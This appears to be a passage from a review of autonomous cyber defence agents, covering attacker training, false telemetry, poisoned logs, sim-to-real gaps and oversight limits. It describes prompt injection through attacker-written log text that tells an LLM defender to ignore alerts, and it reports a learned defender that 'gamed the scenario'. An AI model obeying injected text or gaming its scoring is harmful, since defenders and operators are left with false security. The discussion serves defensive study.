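The table shows the defenders' average scores. The CAGE 4 defenders are a retrained copy of KEEP, H-MARL Expert, a second H-MARL team, and a team of five PPO agents that learned only from local observations. The CyberWheel defender is a single PPO agent. In CyberWheel, higher positive scores are better.

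| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Second H-MARL team | PPO team | CyberWheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| 7-billion-parameter planner, untrained | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| Same, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 |
| PPO attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
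| Trident, trained planner | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

Training clearly helped the planner, which did far more damage to all four CAGE 4 defenders than the untrained version did. This was true even though its averages include programs that failed to run, which the averages for the other language-model planners exclude. Its lead over GPT-4o means less, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Masukawa and colleagues had developed their prompts around the smaller model.

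They summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average degradation of 628%, the mean of four percentages that each depend on how well the defender did against the standard script. The second H-MARL team had the worst final score but the smallest percentage, 138%, because it was already losing 941 points against that script. This is probably the version with a learned master, for which Singh and colleagues reported a loss of only about 182, so something may be wrong with this baseline. Adding up the four defenders' losses before comparing them gives an increase of 376%, which is still very large. But H-MARL Expert, with a 541% degradation, lost about 850 points, while a team that does nothing loses around 6,600 even to the standard attacker.

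The 99% loss of reward in CyberWheel is harder to interpret. The defender earns much of its reward when the attacker falls for decoys, so an attacker that learns to avoid them can eliminate most of the defender's reward whether or not it disrupts more real servers. A count of disrupted servers would distinguish avoiding decoys from doing more damage. The ordinary PPO attacker did slightly better than Trident in this simulator, so the result does not depend on the language model.

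In CAGE 4, the PPO attacker was much weaker than Trident, although it trained for more than three times as many simulated steps (4 million to Trident's 1.2 million). It increased KEEP's loss only to 311 points, and did less harm to the second H-MARL team than the standard script did. A developer who had tested KEEP only against the PPO attacker would have underestimated KEEP's possible loss almost sevenfold. The PPO attacker may have been weaker partly because it chose from a long list of combinations of actions and hosts, including invalid ones that it had to learn to avoid, whereas Trident reused the scripted attacker and changed only its strategy.

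Attackers can do more damage than the full Trident system did. In a version without automatic repair of faulty code, one of three training runs reduced H-MARL Expert's score to −1,358, compared with −850 for the full system.

#### What the attacks say about the defenders

Masukawa and colleagues infer that trained defenders are brittle and that this doesn't show up in tests against fixed attackers. The second inference is well supported, because an attacker using the simulator's ordinary actions could cause much larger losses for each of the four CAGE 4 defenders, and nothing in their published scores indicated this.

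The evidence for brittleness is more mixed. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each defender for about 2,400 episodes before the reported test. An intruder could practise this way on a commercial product or a stolen copy, but would be unlikely to get thousands of attempts on a live network unnoticed. Masukawa and colleagues do not report how an attacker trained on one defender performs against another, which would better represent an intruder with only general knowledge of such defenders. They also do not test a hand-written defender, so the comparison cannot show that learned policies are more fragile than rules.

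Such careful tailoring was hardly necessary against H-MARL Expert, which scored −850 against Trident and −843 against the attacker that Rice and colleagues set by hand. The hand-set attacker used Trident's format for describing a strategy, but no training, search or language model. In one published example, Trident also learned to favour machines it already controlled. Both attackers may therefore exploit the same general weakness, slow recovery from an attacker that stays on the machines it controls, more than anything specific to H-MARL Expert's policy. KEEP lost nearly twice as much to Trident as to the hand-set attacker, so training probably found something beyond this general weakness in KEEP's case, although the two tests used different copies of KEEP.

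*The MAL Simulator*, a September 2026 paper on a simulator built from graphs of possible attacks and defences, reports that every defender tested did significantly worse against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. This attacker preferred a route with fewer observable steps and a shorter total time to compromise. Such a route is harder for any policy to defend, whether written or learned, so some of the drop probably reflects a better attack rather than a failure to generalise.

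### False telemetry

None of these attackers tampers with the defender's sensors. But an intruder can also interfere with telemetry, the alerts and measurements that a defender relies on, by hiding signs of the attack or creating misleading ones elsewhere.

Even random errors can be very damaging. In *The MAL Simulator*, a hand-written heuristic lost 6,147 points with no false alerts and 61,653 with a 1% false-alert rate. A defender called Vejde lost 6,501 and 62,453 points under the same conditions. Doing nothing lost about 81,000 in both cases, so the 1% error rate removed most of the benefit of having a defender. The rate applies to each attack step that the sensors watch for, so with 1,000 such steps it would produce about ten false alerts at a time.

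These errors were random, but an attacker who creates alerts deliberately can choose where and when they appear. In the earlier example of 10,000 hosts, two alerts on the same host meant an 88% chance of compromise, and the defender restored any host whose chance was above one third. Suppose an attacker can set off both detectors on 2% of the clean hosts. About 290 hosts now have two alerts, of which 81 are compromised and 209 are clean. A defender unaware of the trick restores all 290, disrupting 209 healthy machines. If the defender accounts for the false alerts, it calculates a 28% chance of compromise, which is below its threshold, and leaves the 81 compromised machines alone. Better reasoning from the same two alerts does not solve this problem, so the defender needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as the results of examining the machine directly.

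Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build this principle into the order of a defender's actions. Their threat model includes false telemetry and poisoned historical logs. Their system learns from past telemetry which events cause which others, and uses this to map the permitted steps. The defender must go through the evidence-gathering stages before it can take a disruptive action such as isolating a machine, however alarming the first alerts look.

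Two policies then judge each situation. One has a reward for stopping threats, and the other for preventing unjustified interventions. The system measures how far they disagree, for example by the total variation distance

D = ½ Σₐ | π₁(a) − π₂(a) |

where π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. If the first policy would isolate a machine with 80% probability and otherwise gather more evidence, and the second would isolate it with 30% probability, D is 0.5. Above a set threshold, the system stops and asks a person. It also calls for help when a combined rating of the clarity, completeness and confidence of its explanation is too low.

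The compulsory evidence stages are probably the stronger protection, because they limit what one burst of false alerts can trigger. Disagreement between the policies is a less reliable warning. Both policies receive the same telemetry and have the same network design, differing only in their rewards, so convincing false evidence could lead both to the same wrong action. An attacker could also create ambiguous cases so that the system keeps requesting approval and loses its speed advantage.

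### Poisoned training data and misleading logs

An attacker who gets into a network before the main attack can influence what the defender learns. This matters most for methods that learn from the protected network's data. Defenders trained only in a simulator do not learn from the intruder's activity, though someone could still tamper with the simulator or the trained weights.

In the one-host example, an intruder could spend months setting off harmless alerts, until each detector appears to fire on 20% of clean hosts. A defender that estimates its alert rates from the logs would then ignore a host with two alerts, which is the right decision at that rate. Once the intruder stops making noise and attacks, the same two alerts again mean an 88% chance of compromise.

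Methods that keep updating their model, such as Hammar and colleagues' conjectural learning, could learn to treat a gradual change of this kind as normal. Zhang and colleagues' system has a similar weakness because it estimates its map of permitted steps from historical telemetry and re-estimates it when conditions shift. Designers can make poisoning harder by keeping a trusted set of older data, limiting how much recent data can change the model, and having a person review large changes in alert rates. These measures also slow the defender's response to genuine changes in the network.

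Defenders that use language models have another weak point, because they read logs as text and an attacker can write some of that text, including login names, requested web addresses and file names. A file name might contain a claim that a machine is undergoing approved maintenance, or an instruction to ignore an alert. A CAGE 2 policy that receives 52 bits cannot read such a message. Peng and colleagues acknowledged the risk that these messages pose to the central planner in their cloud defence system.

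A format checker or a digital twin would not catch the resulting mistake, because "do nothing" is a valid action that always runs. It is safer to pass the model fixed fields, such as the alert type and host identifier, and to keep free text away from the component that chooses actions. If the model must read the text, the system can check any claim of approved maintenance against a separate record that the intruder cannot edit. It can also require approval for actions that switch off monitoring or reconnect an isolated machine.

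## From simulators to working networks

A defender trained in a simulator can fail on a working network even when the attacker behaves as expected. Hicks and colleagues divide the cause, the sim-to-real gap, into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap is the difference between the task the agent learns and the job it should do, and it depends on what the agent observes, which actions it can choose, how the task represents time and what the agent is rewarded for.

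Running real software on virtual machines narrows the virtualisation gap but does not necessarily narrow the modelling gap. For example, an agent's input may include a bit that shows whether a host is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation because no monitoring tool can supply it reliably. An agent that relies on it will fail on a real network, even if it trained on realistic machines. Designers can also give an agent too little information, since a few bits per host leave out most of what an analyst would read in the logs.

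Time is hard to model in a simulator. In many simulators, the attacker, users and defender take turns, but on a real network they all act at once, and a response may take seconds or many minutes. Simulated episodes also end, and the network then resets. Some intruders wait months before they strike, but an agent trained on short episodes is not rewarded for preventing harm that would come after the last step.

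### From a log entry to a command

To use an agent on real machines, engineers have to build a translator between the two. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, describe one that they built for Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. If someone attacks a file server, it works like this:

1. The server writes a log entry. Wazuh, a security monitoring program, compares the entry with its rules and sends an alert to a central database if one matches.
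2. Every 30 seconds, the translator fetches new alerts. A hand-made table links Wazuh's rules to 11 types of attack step, such as an attempt to exploit a software flaw.
3. The translator adds a fact to its own database: an attempted exploit on the file server. This database also holds earlier events, the connections between machines and the importance of each one.
4. The defender reads the database as a graph and gives each possible action a probability. The translator picks the most probable action, for example isolating the file server.
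5. The translator sends a prepared command through Wazuh. New firewall rules then block traffic between the server and other subnets.
6. The translator records the server as isolated.

Several of these steps went wrong. Nyberg and colleagues wanted to miss as few attacks as possible, so their table linked most alerts they had seen to an attack step, whatever had caused the alert. Some false alarms therefore came from the translation rather than the monitoring rules. Because of another mistake, the defenders never received warnings about attempts to reach other subnets.

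Wazuh also sometimes failed to run a command because its queue was full, but the database still recorded the action as done. An early version of the isolation command cut the machine off from the monitoring server as well, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. An agent trained in an environment where every command works has no incentive to check for such failures.

### The Swedish cyber range study

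The test network had 37 virtual machines, most running Windows, in four subnets. It imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records. In some episodes, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines.

An automated attack program called Lore ran for two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals unopposed. In its guided setting, it ignored machines that were not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chose targets more randomly and had more actions available. Lore started from a log server on which the researchers had accidentally left out the monitoring software, so the defenders could neither see nor remove it there.

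The defenders could only shut a machine down or isolate it. Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders:

- One did nothing.
- A hand-written rule shut down or isolated whatever an alert pointed to.
- A graph-based policy, Vejde, learned from two million steps in the MAL Simulator, with varied attackers, starting points and network layouts.
- A second version of Vejde trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones.

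The evaluation covered 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job using Wazuh's dashboard and a web form. Three faced the guided attacker and two faced the exploratory one. The table shows average returns with simulated users present, and how much of each loss came from the attack and how much from the defender's own actions.

| Defender | Exploratory: return | Attack | Own actions | Guided: return | Attack | Own actions |
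|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2,875 | −1,806 | −1,069 | −2,956 | −2,141 | −815 |
| Vejde, trained with false alerts | −8,597 | −3,032 | −5,565 | −5,812 | −1,655 | −4,157 |
| No action | −10,875 | −10,875 | 0 | −2,883 | −2,883 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | −12,157 | −2,050 | −10,107 | −9,525 | −1,479 | −8,046 |
| Vejde, trained without false alerts | −14,270 | −1,815 | −12,456 | −13,205 | −1,435 | −11,770 |

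Against the exploratory attacker, the Vejde trained with false alerts was the only automated defender that did better than no action. It led by 2,278 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 4,745. With about 30 episodes spread over four combinations of attacker and users, this combination had seven or eight. The standard error is therefore roughly 1,700 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

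Against the guided attacker, doing nothing scored better than every automated defender and slightly better than the human average. Only one of the three human participants did better, with a score of −2,372. This attacker took over few valuable machines, so defenders could prevent little damage. On average, the human participants prevented about 740 points of damage but lost 815 points through their own actions.

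People did much better than the agents against the exploratory attacker. They prevented about 9,100 points of damage and lost 1,069 through their own actions, while the better Vejde agent prevented 7,800 and lost 5,565. Only two people took part, scoring −3,133 and −2,617, so the result is a rough indication of what analysts can do. Some of their advantage may have come from better information, since they worked from Wazuh's dashboard while the agents received only the translated attack steps. They also had time to think during the two-hour attack, and the study did not test whether they could keep up with an intrusion that spreads in minutes.

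Lore's setting affected the returns more than any other factor. Removing up to three machines before an episode made no significant difference to any defender. This suggests that the graph-based policies could also cope with small changes to a network outside the simulator.

### False alarms and the price of downtime

Both learned defenders limited the damage from the attack but scored badly because they disabled too many healthy machines. Nyberg and colleagues measured false alarms by recording the network with no attacker present. Every 30 seconds, each type of attack step on each machine had a 1.7% chance of a false alert without simulated users and a 3.3% chance with them.

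An outside party rated every type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each time step, the defender loses points equal to the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each compromised machine. It also loses the availability rating of each machine it has shut down, and half that rating for each isolated machine. For example, it loses 7 points for a compromised staff computer, 5 for one it has shut down and 2.5 for an isolated one.

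The defenders had no command to restart a machine or lift a block, so a mistake lasted until the end of the episode. Shutting down one staff computer at the start of a two-hour, 240-step episode lost 1,200 points, more than people lost on average through all their defensive actions.

Under these penalties, shutting down a clean staff computer as a precaution makes sense only if the probability that the attacker would otherwise take it is above 5/7 (about 71%). For isolation, the threshold is about 36%, assuming that isolation works. Both figures ignore the attacker's further spread, which would lower them. In the earlier one-host example, which also had a false-alert rate of 3.3%, a host with a single alert had only a 22% chance of being compromised, so a defender that isolated machines on that evidence would usually lose points. The penalties for the file server are even stranger, because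 shutting it down loses 4 points per step, the same as leaving it to the attacker.

The hand-written rule acted on single alerts. Adding users doubled its loss against the guided attacker, as it did for the Vejde trained without false alerts. The loss of the Vejde trained with false alerts rose by 80%. That Vejde waited 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the rule and 85% for the Vejde trained without false alerts. It had trained with a false-alert rate of 1%, less than a third of the rate it met with users present, so training at the measured rate might have made it more cautious.

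*The MAL Simulator* had reported that this kind of hand-written rule was the best defender when alerts were perfect, but that a learned defender did better when they were noisy. The cyber range results also support training with noise. They also show that beating a crude rule is a low standard, because doing nothing may work better than either the rule or the learned defender.

The ranking also depends on the penalties. By the published averages, a compromise would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the better Vejde to beat doing nothing against the guided attacker with users present, and about 1.25 times as much without users. Against the exploratory attacker, the better Vejde would stay ahead even if a compromise counted nearly 30% less. A hospital and a defence archive could therefore reasonably choose different defenders based on the same results.

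The do-nothing baseline also revealed that Lore had not been working properly for a number of rounds. The researchers had credited their defenders with stopping Lore until they ran an episode with no defence. From then on, they started each day with an undefended attack to check that Lore still worked. In another early version, the simulated users kept turning machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers removed that ability, although real staff might well turn machines back on too.

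### Earlier tests on emulated networks

Nyberg and colleagues found only a handful of earlier studies that had tested reinforcement learning defenders on emulated networks, all with fewer than ten hosts. Iturbe and colleagues trained theirs directly on four virtual hosts and a digital measurement system, with 13 types of action. Training this way avoids the gap between simulator and test network, but it took considerable time even at that size. They included no users and do not mention false alerts. Le and colleagues used five hosts and gave the defender a list of the attack steps already carried out. Hughes and colleagues used four hosts and seven types of action, and summarised the network as totals, such as the number of alerts, which hides where each alert occurred.

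Each of these defenders assumed a fixed network. The test without users also could not measure how a defender copes with false alerts from ordinary work. Such alerts added to the losses of every automated defender that took action in the Swedish study. Hammar and Stadler's threshold strategies had already run on a larger emulated network, but they decided only when to act, not on which machine, and a defender that must choose among dozens of machines can make many more mistakes.

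#### The British programme

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, funded by the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, extended its work to physical equipment. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the research, describes a four-year project due to end in March 2025. One aim was to train a defender in the PrimAITE simulator and move it to PalisAIDE, an environment with virtual machines and real hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report of some success, though the transfer took a great deal of engineering. Frazer-Nash (2025) also announced a "world-first demonstration" of autonomous defence in a representative military industrial system.

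In another of the programme's trials, a defender protected a test rig made up of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. It responded to a staged attack by blocking particular connections while leaving the machines running. By 2024, the programme's trained defenders had protected networks of up to about twenty nodes. These trials show that a learned policy can send working commands to real equipment, but a short staged attack is much less demanding than weeks of ordinary work, in which nearly every alert may be false.

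An early result also shows why a good simulator score is not enough to justify moving an agent to hardware. According to the programme's slides for the Black Hat security conference, a learned defender outscored a rule-based one "but gamed the scenario". The learned defender also adapted to a mistake in the environment's configuration, and needed less work than the rule-based one after the environment changed.

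### Moving an agent between simulators

An agent that cannot move from one simulator to another is unlikely to manage the larger step to real machines. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tested transfer between simulators with attackers, so their results apply only indirectly to defence. They trained the attackers in Cyberwheel and ran them, without retraining, in NetSecGame, which has a similar design, and in CyberBattleSim, which is very different.

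A hand-written translator describes each host by the stage the attack has reached there. The agent chooses a host on which to advance the attack, and the translator turns this choice into an action that the new simulator accepts. Saika and colleagues also trained an encoder, a small neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike. A second network learns to identify which simulator each observation came from, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

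| Method | Wins in NetSecGame | Wins in CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.2% | 0% |
| Trained attacker, no translator | 13.5% | – |
| With translator | 47.4% | 0% |
| With translator and encoder | 45.2% | 100% |

In the similar simulator, the translator was enough. In CyberBattleSim, the attacker with only the translator did nothing because the same numbers had a different meaning there. Adding the encoder solved the problem, though the 100% result comes from 20 episodes on a simple chain of machines. But with the encoder, the attacker won only 60.5% of episodes in its original simulator, compared with 99.1% without it.

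There is less evidence about real machines. Saika and colleagues compared how often agents used each type of action with how often an agent run on an emulated network did. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical, was 0.111 for the original attacker and between 0.085 and 0.087 for the translated ones. But an agent can match these proportions and still act on the wrong machines. Saika and colleagues leave full tests in emulation to future work, and expect problems from delayed results, services that behave unpredictably and exploits that do not fit the installed software. A defender would also need translators, and would have to adjust to a different false-alarm rate in each new environment.

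### What organisations use today

Organisations that automate their response still mostly rely on playbooks, and use AI tools for analysis under human supervision. Rice and colleagues knew of no defender trained by reinforcement learning on a production network. The joint guidance *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (NCSC New Zealand, August 2026) covers the use of AI in response and recovery as well as detection, but describes organisations as still exploring what AI can do for them.

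*Cyber Shield* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a national programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the plans include automatic blocking of known malicious domains, and agents that share information between organisations to contain intruders. Each organisation would keep control of its own agents. The NCSC acknowledges "significant delivery challenges" and intends to start with limited trials in government and critical infrastructure.

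In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in *One does not simply defend agentically* why defenders cannot simply copy what attackers do with AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that an attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may mean that the response worked, that the intruder is hiding or that there was never an intruder.

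Mistakes are also usually more harmful for defenders than for attackers, because defenders work on the systems they are trying to protect. A bad firewall rule can stop the business as effectively as an intruder could. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He thinks agentic defence is not yet ready to rely on, and advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, while they keep improving their security by ordinary means.

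The Swedish results support the point about live systems, since most automated defenders lost more through their own actions than through the attack. They give weaker support for having a person weigh every action, even one as harmless as placing a decoy. Chismon's own framework rates the risk of automating each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, blocking one known malicious domain is a good candidate for automation because an administrator can undo it in seconds, while shutting down a payroll server with no command to restart it is a poor candidate.

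### Limits on automated action

The simplest limit is a short list of permitted actions. In the Swedish study, the defenders could run only two prepared commands and could not act on the subnet containing the monitoring system. A faulty policy could still shut down the wrong machine, but it could not delete files or switch off the logs that would reveal its mistake.

General advice for AI agents follows the same principle. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC called for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access controls. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, plan for ways it could fail, log what it does and have an emergency shutdown. These measures are harder to apply to an automated defender than to an office assistant. A defender that can isolate any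 server needs powerful credentials, which make it a valuable target, and an intruder who triggered its emergency shutdown would disable the defence.

Testing before deployment can show which permissions an agent should have. For the British programme, the defence company QinetiQ developed a six-phase process that gathers evidence on whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose, and updates a list of risks after each round. QinetiQ tried the process on defenders that another organisation had trained, according to its report *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*. Testing by a separate organisation is useful because developers may not notice that their agent has learned to exploit the scoring rules.

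An operator can also limit the total disruption. If the Swedish defenders had been allowed to keep up to three staff computers shut down at once, and had needed approval for anything else, their unapproved actions could have lost at most 3,600 points. The Vejde trained without false alerts lost about 12,000. But an intruder who knew about the limit could set off three false alarms first, and the defender would then have to wait for a person before responding to the real attack. The operator therefore needs someone on call who can answer quickly, and a way to reverse the earlier shutdowns.
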